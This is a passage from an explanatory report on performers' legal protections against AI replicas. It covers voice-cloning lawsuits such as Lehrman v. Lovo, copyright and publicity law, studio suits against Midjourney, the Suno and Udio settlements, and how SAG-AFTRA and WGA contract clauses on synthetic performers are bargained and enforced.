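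California has a statute that covers a person's actual voice and a separate, court-made claim that covers imitation. The imitation claim grew out of a 1980s Ford commercial. After Bette Midler turned down the job, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that Midler could sue, because her voice was distinctive and widely known and the agency had deliberately imitated it to sell a product. Tom Waits won about $2.5 million from the snack company Frito-Lay on similar grounds. A working audiobook narrator would struggle to meet that test, since few listeners can identify a narrator by voice.

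Copyright gives less protection against imitation. A publisher or record label often owns a recording instead of the performer, and under the Copyright Act even the owner cannot stop someone from making a new recording that merely imitates the old one, however closely. The rule permits sound-alike recordings by cover bands and impersonators, and it applies equally to those made by machines.

Copyright doesn't protect style because it covers the expression of an idea, not the idea or the method. If the first cartoonist to draw people with dots for eyes owned that look, later cartoonists would need permission to use it, and most illustrators learned by imitating somebody. But an imitator who also copies the expression can infringe. In 1987 a New York judge ruled that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan. The poster shared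 the cover's sketchy style, but it also copied the layout, the lettering and details of the buildings.

### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

In 2019 and 2020, anonymous buyers on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, hired the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage for small recording jobs. Sage received $400 for what the buyer called test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that the buyer said were for academic research. Both actors asked how the buyer would use the recordings and got written assurances that the use would be internal.

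In July 2023 they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They found that Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software, was offering clones of their voices to subscribers under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. Lovo admitted making the voices from the Fiverr recordings, but said it had permission and that sales were negligible. The actors sued in May 2024.

Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the whole case. To decide such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true and asks whether it would support a legal claim. Oetken's July 2025 ruling divided the case as follows.

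| Claim | What it concerned | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity | Selling and advertising the cloned voices | Survived |
| Contract | Breaking the promises in the Fiverr messages | Survived |
| New York consumer law | Telling subscribers they had full commercial rights to the voices | Survived |
| Copyright in the original recording | Playing part of Sage's recording to investors and online | Survived |
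| Copyright, training | Using the recordings to train the software | Failed, with leave to amend |
| Copyright, output | Generating new speech in the cloned voices | Failed |
| Trademark | Suggesting that the actors were affiliated with Lovo | Failed |
| Fraud | Making promises that Lovo never meant to keep | Failed |

The copyright claim over output failed because copyright in a recording does not cover imitations of it, and Lovo's software produced new sentences in the actors' voices rather than copying the sentences they had recorded. The trademark claim failed because trademark law protects signs that identify the seller, and an actor's voice is the service she sells.

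The publicity claim survived several objections. Lovo argued that because New York had amended its law in 2021 to cover digital replicas of dead performers, the law must exclude replicas of living ones. Oetken replied that New York's highest court had already applied the older sections to computer-generated images of living people, and that voices should be treated the same way. He also held that giving the voices invented names did not defeat the claim. He accepted that the one-year limit for suing might restart whenever the software produced new speech in a cloned voice. This could help performers, who may not discover a clone until long after it goes on sale.

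The Fiverr messages were important to the actors' case because Fiverr's standard terms gave voice-over buyers broad rights, except for use in commercials. Without the messages, Lovo would have had a stronger argument that it could train on the recordings. A voice actor who asks a client to confirm the permitted uses in writing has a contract claim that doesn't depend on whether the voice is recognisable or on the law of any particular state.

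The actors filed a new version of their training claim three weeks after the ruling, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Before the judge ruled, Lovo filed for bankruptcy on 27 May under Chapter 7, which winds up a business and divides what is left among its creditors, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). Oetken paused the lawsuit the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities figure can hardly include a serious estimate of what the actors might win.

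Lovo had advertised that it used thousands of voices. If just a thousand actors had valid claims and the bankruptcy cost nothing, each would collect about $245, less than Lovo originally paid Sage. Oetken noted that subscribers who used the voices commercially could also be liable under New York law. An advertiser may be better able to pay than a start-up, but the actor has to find the advertisement first and sue in time.

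### Sound-alikes and borrowed names

Because of Lovo's admission, the actors did not have to argue about where the voices came from. David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, has a harder case. He sued Google because he believes that a male voice in NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates his. Google says that it hired a professional actor for the voice. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge has let the case go ahead. Two people can sound alike by chance, so if Google's account is right, Greene will probably need evidence like Midler's, which showed that the agency wanted a singer who sounded like her.

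Musicians are testing whether the use of an artist's name can support a legal claim when imitation of the artist's style cannot. On 31 August 2026, Jason Isbell, David Lowery and others sued Suno, which generates songs from written instructions. They say that Suno indexes artists' names and uses them to reproduce the artists' styles, and that their case does not depend on copyright (Stereogum, *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno For Violating Rights*, 2026). Suno replied that naming an artist to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, 2026).

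Suno's argument has some force, since reviewers compare singers all the time and a session guitarist may advertise that he can play like someone famous. The musicians' best answer is that a company that uses thousands of artists' names to sell songs is doing what the right of publicity exists to prevent. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case and that The Chicks and 15 other artists joined it. The refusal does not settle who is right. Even if the musicians win, Suno might only have to block artists' names, and users could then describe the same style in other words.

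### The replica statutes

Several legislatures have written AI into these laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any voice, real or simulated, that is readily identifiable as a particular person's. It also covers anyone who knowingly offers a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies of identifiable people. Lovo's cloning service might have met that description. The maker of a general music generator would argue that copying particular singers is not its main purpose.

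California and New York have concentrated on contracts. Since January 2025, neither state enforces a clause that lets a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person if the clause does not describe the intended uses with reasonable precision and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. These rules address displacement more directly than the others, because they deal with replacing a performer's own work. Companies can easily satisfy them, since a clearly worded clause binds even a performer who had no lawyer or union. Both states also let the heirs of dead performers sue over unauthorised replicas.

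The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create a national right covering everybody's voice and appearance, which Congress has considered for several years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Online platforms would have to remove replicas that the person had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a cosponsor, presents it chiefly as protection against scammers and predators (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). That helps explain why it has support in both parties and why it contains little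 about jobs.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in June 2025, planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. It put the right in copyright law, which normally protects works, not faces. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice published without their consent, and could claim compensation. Performers would get separate protection against imitations of their performances. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. It would apply only in Denmark, so a Danish actor would still have to rely on foreign law against a clone circulating elsewhere.

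All these laws protect an identifiable person. None gives a performer a claim against a voice or face that nobody recognises.

### Copied characters and pictures

Copyright is more useful when an AI system reproduces a particular picture or character. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. The studios object to Midjourney copying their characters in training and to it delivering pictures of those characters to subscribers, according to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). Their complaints set Midjourney's versions of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek beside the originals. The objection to delivering pictures avoids some of the difficulties of training cases, because a judge can compare the two pictures directly and a near-copy of a film character is harder to defend as something new.

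The studios also have to show who made the copy. If Midjourney did, it is directly liable. If the subscriber who typed the instruction did, the studios need secondary liability, which makes one party answer for another's infringement. In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to throw out one of the secondary liability claims, citing the Supreme Court's decision that year in a dispute between Cox, an internet provider, and Sony's music company. Midjourney argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe (MLex, 2026), and that the studios had no evidence that it encouraged users to copy (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The direct claims would stand even if the court agreed.

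In a parallel case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator, a federal judge in California let both kinds of claim proceed in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that the generator's near-perfect likenesses of characters infringed the studios' rights. In the Midjourney case, the parties are now disputing evidence. Midjourney wants details of the studios' own use of generative AI, and in June it failed to obtain the studios' prompts that had not produced the pictures in their complaint. At a hearing on 17 August, a judge questioned whether the limits on such evidence were too tight, since the studios' own practices might be relevant to fair use, according to Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026).

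An independent artist can use the same theory if an AI system reproduces a distinctive character she owns, such as the hero of a long-running web comic. She would probably have to sue alone. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that plaintiffs may have to litigate every alleged infringement separately because each output differs from the original, which makes a class action like *Bartz* much harder to build. An AI company can also respond to such a claim by filtering out the character and continuing to sell the rest of the product.

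*Andersen v. Stability AI* concerned a more general resemblance between AI output and artists' work. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz at first argued that every picture from an image generator was an unlawful derivative of the pictures used to train it. They also conceded that a given output was unlikely to match any particular training image closely. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case in October 2023, partly because of that concession.

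The artists then made a different argument, that the model itself contains compressed copies of their pictures, so a company distributing the model also distributes the copies. Orrick allowed this claim to proceed in August 2024. It raises the same question that divided the courts in Munich and London, and it does not require the artists to find a matching output. He also let some of the artists pursue Midjourney under trademark law for publishing a list of artists whose styles its system could imitate. As in the Suno case, the artists could base an argument on the use of their names but not on the imitation of their styles.

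### The settlements with Udio and Suno

The major record labels sued Suno and its rival Udio in June 2024. Since imitating a recording is lawful, they based their cases on the copying of recordings for training and cited outputs that resembled famous songs as evidence. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with both companies the following month. Sony Music was still suing Udio in June 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits* (2026), though that article is a weak source that gives the wrong year for the original lawsuits.

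Unlike the *Bartz* settlement, these settlements changed the products. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they had made. When customers complained, it reopened downloads for 48 hours. It agreed to relaunch as a licensed service in which songs stay on its own platform. That matters to working musicians because advertisers cannot use a song that stays on Udio. Suno made smaller concessions, and businesses can still buy cheap background music from it. It agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones, restrict downloads to paying customers and cap how many songs most of them could download each month.

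Musicians' share of the money is uncertain. The labels said that artists could choose whether to allow the use of their voices, names and likenesses, and that those who took part would earn from it, but they did not publish the sums or a formula. For some digital radio, American law requires 45 percent of royalties to go directly to the featured artists and 5 percent to session players and backing singers. That rule does not cover private AI licences, so the label receives the money first and pays each musician only what her contract requires. Under a typical contract, if a singer still owes the label $50,000 from her advance and the label credits her with $1,000 from an AI deal, it reduces her debt to $49,000 and pays her nothing.

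A session drummer who worked for a flat fee may have no royalty account, and independent musicians have no part in the labels' deals. The deals probably leave a composer who has lost jingle commissions to Suno worse off in one respect, because a licence makes the replacement lawful and removes a reason for cautious clients to avoid Suno.

### A narrator who resembles no one

Suppose a publisher used to pay a narrator $2,500 to record a ten-hour audiobook. It now uses a synthetic voice that an AI company blended from thousands of recordings. Listeners like the voice, and it doesn't remind them of the narrator or any other real person.

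The narrator has no publicity claim, because the publisher has not used her voice. Oetken distinguished between copying a whole voice and borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch, and Lehrman and Sage had alleged that their clones were not composites. Copyright does not help her with the output either, because it allows even close imitation. The consumer-law claim against Lovo depended on Lovo selling rights it did not have, whereas a company that has cloned nobody can truthfully promise the same rights.

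She may have a claim if the company trained on her recordings. She would need to own them, which many narrators do not, and the company could plead fair use. If she made the recordings under a contract that limited their use, she could sue for breach, as Lehrman and Sage did. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI and other voice technology, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

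New York has one law on synthetic performers who do not resemble a real person. Since June 2026, it has required advertisers who knowingly use one to disclose it, with a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation. The law does not require anyone's consent and exempts audio advertisements, so it would not help even a narrator who worked in advertising. Some union contracts go further and require notice or bargaining before a producer uses a synthetic performer.

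A company that fears a publicity claim can therefore easily avoid one by blending voices or hiring a few actors who agree to be cloned. Those actors get paid, perhaps once, and their cloned voices can read any number of books. Stronger replica laws make this approach more attractive to AI companies but do not restore the narrator's lost $2,500.

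## Negotiating AI terms in a union contract

A collective agreement can cover synthetic voices and faces that resemble no real person, which publicity law does not, because an employer can agree to terms that no statute requires. The union has to win those terms in bargaining. American law requires employers to bargain over some technology decisions, but not clearly over all of them.

### When an employer has to bargain

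The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to negotiate in good faith with its workers' union over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, which are called mandatory subjects. Either side may hold out over a mandatory subject until the talks deadlock, and the union may strike over it. An employer can decline to discuss other subjects, and the Supreme Court held in 1958 that neither side may hold up a contract over them.

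Payment for a digital replica is a form of wages, so a studio has to bargain over it. It is less clear whether a studio must bargain over a decision to replace the worker with an AI system. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, who did the same jobs in the same plant. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that a cleaning company could drop an unprofitable client without bargaining over the decision, although it had to bargain over the effects on the workers. The Court expressly left open whether employers must bargain over decisions to automate.

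A union would argue that a studio using AI to generate the same kind of scripts for the same shows is in the same position as Fibreboard, because it has only changed the source of the labour. The studio would cite Justice Stewart's concurrence in that case. Neither side can be sure of winning, so a union that wants a say in the decision to use AI is better off getting a written promise. The duty to bargain over the effects of that decision is firmer and covers matters such as severance, transfers and retraining, but the employer has usually already decided by then.

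A union can also waive the employer's duty to bargain. Many contracts have a management-rights clause, which may let the employer introduce new methods or equipment without further bargaining. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, made it easier for employers to rely on such clauses in 2019 and harder again in 2024. A union preparing to ask for AI terms should read that clause first.

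Even where the duty applies, the employer must bargain but need not agree. An employer that has negotiated honestly to a genuine deadlock may put its last offer into effect. The union's main response is to strike, but most contracts forbid strikes until they expire.

### What gives a union leverage

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The AMPTP, which bargains for the studios, rejected the proposal and offered an annual meeting about technology. The writers then struck for 148 days and got a full article on AI in their contract. The actors' strike the same year lasted 118 days, according to The News International's *Hollywood studios and actors union find common ground on AI*.

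Neither union struck in 2026. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, credits an early start and the studios' memory of the 2023 strikes, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. The union opened talks in February, about four months earlier than usual. They ran for five weeks, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended on 2 May after six more days, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026).

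A strike threat is weaker when there is less work to withhold. When writers ratified their 2026 contract, union leaders described it as a deal made during an industry contraction (WGA, 2026). Their priority was the union's health fund, which should receive $280 million in new money from the companies over four years. The AI terms changed much less.

### The clauses and their weak points

Every other AI term in a contract depends on its definitions. The writers' 2023 contract defines generative AI as technology that learns patterns from data and produces content from them, and excludes older software of the kind used for visual effects. The actors' 2023 contract tied its main type of replica to the performer's physical participation, which usually meant a scan. Producers can now build a replica from the film's ordinary footage. The parties therefore clarified in 2026 that a replica made without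 a scan gets the same protection, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

The 2026 definition of a synthetic performer, which the contract now calls a "Synthetic", also has gaps. It applies to an AI-generated figure in a role for which the producer has hired no human. The figure must give the clear impression of being a human performer, resemble no identifiable person and not have a human's voice. The rules on synthetics therefore probably don't cover an AI-generated body voiced by an actor, or an AI-generated talking dragon.

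Notice clauses exist because workers can't refuse or bargain over a use of AI they don't know about. A producer must give an actor at least 48 hours' notice before making a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary of the 2023 deal (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), but that is little time to find a lawyer. A studio must tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI, but this depends on the studio knowing, or admitting, that a junior executive used a chatbot. The writers' guild can also call a meeting at least twice a year about a company's AI plans, but only under confidentiality agreements, so its leaders may learn things they cannot tell members.

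Under the consent clauses, a producer must get an actor's informed agreement both to make a replica and to use it. Since 2026 the producer also needs an "articulable business reason" to request a scan, but does not have to volunteer it. An actor hired for a day can refuse, but the producer can then cast someone else. A producer needs no new consent to alter a performance digitally if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a producer could rewrite the script afterwards and claim that the altered scene matched it. Under the 2026 contract, only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts. The contract also requires consent before a producer uses a replica to dub an actor into another language, but only for films and shows that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027.

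Pay clauses are meant to remove the saving a producer gets from copying an actor. The actor is usually paid for the replica's work, and also receives residuals (payments for later showings) if the same work in person would have earned them. Until 2026, there was no minimum for a replica the producer had not made, such as one an actor had commissioned and licensed out. The minimum is now a day performer's rate plus residuals. Stars will negotiate far more, but unknown actors will probably be paid only the minimum.

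Credit is mainly an issue for writers. If an executive gives a writer a chatbot's draft to rewrite, the writers' 2023 contract does not treat the draft as "literary material", the term for writing that earns credit and pay. The draft therefore does not reduce the writer's credit, and the studio cannot use it to justify a smaller fee. A studio also cannot require a writer to use AI. These terms protect writers who are hired, but a studio can still hire fewer of them.

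Some of the firmest limits on replacing workers with AI are staffing rules that don't mention AI. Writers won minimum staffing for television writers' rooms in 2023. On many pay-television and streaming dramas, a company must also keep at least two of those writers on during filming, besides the showrunner who leads them. The memorandum of agreement by WGA (2026) extends that rule to series whose writers' room overlaps with filming by up to three weeks, for rooms that open from January 2027. A studio cannot fill either place with software. However, the rule covers only series shot entirely in the United States or Canada, so a studio can avoid it by filming elsewhere. For actors, the comparable term stops producers from using a replica to avoid hiring a background performer.

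Training clauses are the newest AI terms in both unions' contracts. Under the writers' contract, a company must notify the guild in writing when an outside firm pays to license scripts for training a "public-facing commercially available" AI system that creates new outputs. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause does not cover a studio that trains its own model, a licence to an affiliate, or a model that only the studio will use. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on its film library for Lionsgate's own use, and a similar deal today would probably require no notice. The clause also sets no price, no deadline for the notice and no consequence if the talks fail.

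The 2026 actors' contract also bars producers from using a performer's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without that term, a studio might finish a series with replicas of striking actors. Producers can still make alterations that need no consent. However, actors normally strike after their contract has ended, and SAG-AFTRA told members in 2023 that the arbitration terms of their previous contract no longer applied after it ended. Unless the parties arranged for arbitration to continue, the union may have to take a breach during a strike to the Labor Board or a court.

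### From 2023 to 2026

The writers' AI terms changed little between the 2023 and 2026 contracts. The 2026 agreement, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps all the 2023 protections and adds the training notice, according to the WGA's summary. In 2023 the guild had only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was unlawful or broke the contract. The notice goes only slightly further, but because a screenwriter usually has no copyright claim of her own over the script, the guild's request for a meeting may be her only way to get a share of the licence fee.

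SAG-AFTRA had failed to get a ban on AI training in 2023 too. In its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, the union told members that no entertainment guild had won one and that the courts were still deciding the underlying law. In 2026 it got almost the same notice clause as the writers.

The actors won more on replicas. Besides the changes to consent and pay, producers must now limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to keep them secure. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to answer a request for approval. These rules keep producers from avoiding the contract by selling replicas to a company that never signed it.

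Synthetic performers were the harder issue, because consent and pay rules don't apply when there is no person to ask or pay. The 2023 contract gave the union notice and a chance to bargain over their use. In 2025, publicity for Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", made the issue urgent. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a fee that became known as the "Tilly tax". A producer that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role.

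Studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and the studios dislike setting terms for technology with no established use. The argument is not very strong, because a fee on something nobody does costs nothing. The refusal suggests that the studios wanted to keep the option of using synthetic performers cheap.

The studios accepted what the contract calls a principle strongly favouring human performances. They agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production, and they must show that value in comparison with both a human performer and a digital replica of one. The parties did not define "significant additional value". The union can take a breach to arbitration, even though the promise covers only what the studios intend.

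Because the fee is predictable, a rich studio can pay it and use a synthetic performer anyway. The test leaves a studio unsure what a synthetic performer will cost, and Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty is itself a deterrent. The uncertainty may not last, though, because once an arbitrator has accepted one studio's reasons, other studios can copy them.

### One synthetic role from notice to arbitration

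Suppose a studio is making a streaming thriller under the 2026 contract and wants a synthetic hotel receptionist with four lines. A human actor would need two days. At the union minimum of roughly $1,280 a day, the part would cost about $2,600, plus benefit contributions and any residuals.

The studio first has to notify SAG-AFTRA and explain what the synthetic performer adds. A saving of $2,600 is unlikely to persuade the union. Crabtree-Ireland gave examples of plausible reasons, including a performance too dangerous or physically impossible for a human and a character who is artificial in the story. For a dangerous scene, the union would ask why the studio could not use a replica of a consenting, paid actor instead.

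The notice starts a bargaining period of about 26 days. The studio may agree to cast a human or use a replica. The two sides may also settle on a payment, which would amount to a Tilly tax for one role. If they don't agree, the studio can go ahead and risk arbitration.

Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take roughly a month. That leaves only a few days after the bargaining period, so the estimate probably does not include a contested arbitration, which often takes many months in American labour disputes. If the union wins, it can seek damages "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned. The podcast's summary describes the possible damages as unlimited, but an arbitrator would need a reason to award, for example, $50,000 for a part that would have paid a human $2,600.

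A sensible producer would not delay casting for four weeks to save $2,600, so for small parts the process may work nearly as well as a ban. More money is at stake in a major role. Under one of the contract's new package deals for half-hour series, a performer receives at least $19,846 an episode, or about $159,000 for eight episodes. A studio that plans a series a year ahead can easily fit 26 days of talks into its schedule. It might argue that a character who never ages, or who can appear in ten languages at once, brings significant additional value. An arbitrator would have to decide whether this adds value to the production or only benefits the studio financially.

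### Commercials, video games, Blizzard and television animation

Advertisers accepted a per-use payment for synthetic performers a year before the film studios refused one. Under the 2025 commercials contracts, an advertiser that uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal on camera pays 1.5 times the session fee, which is the basic charge for a day's recording or filming. It also pays pension and health contributions on that amount and on the further fees a human would have earned while the advertisement ran. These details come from *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs transform in the digital age* (2025) by DLA Piper, the law firm that negotiated for the advertisers.

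The payment may not deter much. For example, a performer might earn a $1,000 session fee and another $4,000 while the advertisement runs. With contributions at the 19.95 percent rate that many advertisers pay, hiring her costs about $6,000. Going by DLA Piper's wording, a synthetic performer costs about $2,600, made up of $1,500 and about $1,100 in contributions. For a replica of her, the advertiser pays her 1.5 session fees and the normal fees for use, so it saves little or nothing. An advertiser who looks only at fees would therefore choose the synthetic performer, leaving her without work. If every performer in the commercial is synthetic, the parties only have to negotiate in good faith over what contribution, if any, the advertiser pays.

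The contract also bars producers from using "digital doubles" to evade its terms, according to SAG-AFTRA's memorandum of agreement (2025). The contract expires on 31 March 2028, two years before the film and television contracts, so advertisers and the union will be the first to renegotiate with evidence of how often anyone paid.

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and stayed out for almost eleven months. Their 2025 agreement requires consent and disclosure for replicas and lets a performer suspend consent to new replica material during a strike. The film agreement, won a year later, instead bars the producer from using the replica during a strike, which is safer for performers who fear that employers will remember who objected. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* reports that the game companies also agreed to pay benefit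 contributions of 17 percent, rising to 17.5 percent on 31 October 2026.

Those contracts cover game performers but not the staff who make the games. In September 2026 nearly 1,900 workers at Blizzard Entertainment, the Microsoft-owned maker of *World of Warcraft*, ratified their first contracts after two years of bargaining (Lang, 2026, *Nearly 1,900 Blizzard Workers Ratify First Union Contracts*). Their union, the Communications Workers of America, had an advantage that most unions lack, because Microsoft had agreed in 2022 not to resist its organising.

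Blizzard's union contracts require it to discuss, evaluate and bargain over AI in the workplace. This settles much of the doubt left by *Fibreboard*, because the union no longer has to prove that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining. Blizzard does not have to pay a fee for replacing a worker with AI, but everyone laid off, whatever the cause, gets four extra weeks of severance and 14 months of priority for open jobs across the unionised parts of the company. The severance and job priority may help a concept artist whose drawings belong to Blizzard more than an AI clause would, because she does not have to prove that AI caused her layoff.

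The television animation contract shows how terms won in one negotiation spread to another. Voice actors got their first AI terms for animation in a contract ratified in 2024. Their next agreement keeps those terms and adds the AI gains from the 2026 film and television deal, according to Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. Wages rise 3 percent a year for four years, and the contract runs to 30 June 2030. Members ratified it on 29 October 2026 with about 95 percent in favor, according to Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. SAG-AFTRA reported a similar share, 95.52 percent, for the previous contract.

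### Did the unions win enough?

Crabtree-Ireland defends the 2026 actors' deal by arguing that a complete ban on synthetic performers would not bind AI companies outside the union's contracts, and that studios reasonably fear losing business to those companies. He described the door on synthetics as nearly closed. The union could enforce a ban against the studios that signed it, like any other contract term, but unsigned competitors could then undercut those studios, and no contract with the AMPTP alone can prevent that.

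The studios wanted flexibility and stability. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), they proposed the four-year term, a year longer than usual, for stability, and the union agreed only after they made the extra year worthwhile. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the process lets the two sides discuss AI on real projects and could lead to more concrete terms in the next contract. That is a fair argument for vague wording, since few people in 2023 could have written good rules for the tools of 2026. But a studio can use the four years to build synthetic roles into its plans, and the union would then have to bargain against an established practice.

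Critics in the union wanted stronger protections. In 2023 Justine Bateman, an actor and director who had advised the union on AI, argued that the clause on synthetic performers allowed studios to use human-looking AI instead of actors. Evidence of opposition in 2026 is less direct. Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*, a summary by a news aggregator, quotes an article's claim that some actors will see anything short of a ban as a failure. Crabtree-Ireland said that members felt more secure than in 2023 but still had a "very, very strong concern about AI".

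The 2026 contract passed by a much larger margin than the 2023 one, but with half the turnout, according to figures from SAG-AFTRA and from TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The last two columns show each side's share of the vote multiplied by turnout.

| SAG-AFTRA film and television contract | For | Against | Turnout | Members voting for | Members voting against |
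|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78.33% | 21.67% | 38.15% | 29.9% | 8.3% |
| 2026 | 91.42% | 8.58% | 19.25% | 17.6% | 1.7% |

Open opposition fell by four-fifths, but support among the whole membership fell too. Some members who disliked the 2026 deal may not have voted, because few expected it to fail. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) described ratification as widely expected. Writers also cast fewer votes in 2026, but opposition grew among those who voted. About 99 percent of some 8,500 voters approved the contract that ended the writers' 2023 strike, while about 90 percent approved the 2026 contract, by 4,282 votes to 456.

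Ratification is also a poor test of what members think of an AI clause, because they vote on the whole package. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA warned that if members voted no, the old contract's terms would apply without arbitration, and the studios might withdraw some of their concessions. An actor who thought the AI terms were weak could reasonably vote yes to get the wage rise. Members who find the "significant additional value" test too weak probably can't strike to change it until the summer of 2030.

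## Enforcing AI terms once they are signed

SAG-AFTRA's members may have to wait until 2030 to strike for stronger AI terms, but the union can act sooner against a studio that breaks the terms it signed. The usual route is grievance arbitration before a private, neutral arbitrator. The union normally controls the case, so an actor or reporter who believes an employer broke an AI clause can seldom go to arbitration alone, and the union may decide the claim is too weak or too expensive to pursue.

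### From discovery to a hearing

Someone has to notice a breach before the terms can be enforced. Politico, the American political news company, put AI-written text on its own homepage, where its journalists could easily see it. Most uses are harder to spot. An actor may recognise her own face in a film, but a screenwriter can't tell from reading a draft whether a chatbot produced part of it. Software that claims to detect AI text makes mistakes, so an arbitrator will want invoices, file histories or testimony, and the employer holds most of that evidence.

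American labour law requires an employer to hand over information that the union needs to represent its members, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1967 that this includes information for deciding whether to pursue a grievance. A union that suspects the company is using an AI tool can ask which tool it is, when the company started using it and who checks the output. The union may have to explain why it needs the contract with the AI supplier, and the employer can ask for confidentiality.

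If the employer refuses to provide information for a grievance, the union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, but the charge may take longer to resolve than the grievance. In the NLRB's *Miami Nights, LLC* case, a charge against a production company, apparently over such a refusal, was filed in December 2024 and withdrawn a year later.

The grievance is a written complaint, which the union must file by a deadline in the contract. Managers and union representatives then meet, and they settle most grievances at this stage. If they can't, the union demands arbitration, and the two sides choose an arbitrator and usually split the fee. At the hearing, lawyers question witnesses, much as in a trial without a jury. The union has to prove that the employer broke the AI clause, whereas in a dismissal case the employer usually has to prove that it had good cause.

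The employer can generally keep using the disputed tool until the arbitrator rules. A federal judge can order it to stop during that time, but only in narrow circumstances, such as when the delay would make the award worthless.

### What an arbitrator can order

Arbitrators get their authority from the contract, so they can enforce the AI terms the parties agreed to but can't add better ones. Within that limit, they can order the employer to stop the breach, restore the earlier arrangement, bargain, or pay workers what the breach cost them.

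Dismissals have the clearest remedy. In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered *The Washington Post* to reinstate Karen Attiah, an opinion writer it had fired over social media posts, with full back pay and lost benefits (Williams, 2026, *Washington Post ordered to reinstate Black opinion writer fired after Charlie Kirk*). The arbitrator could calculate the loss because one employee had lost her salary. But if a newspaper launches an AI tool without notice, nobody can say which reporter would otherwise have done the work, so the arbitrator may declare a breach and leave the two sides to negotiate a remedy.

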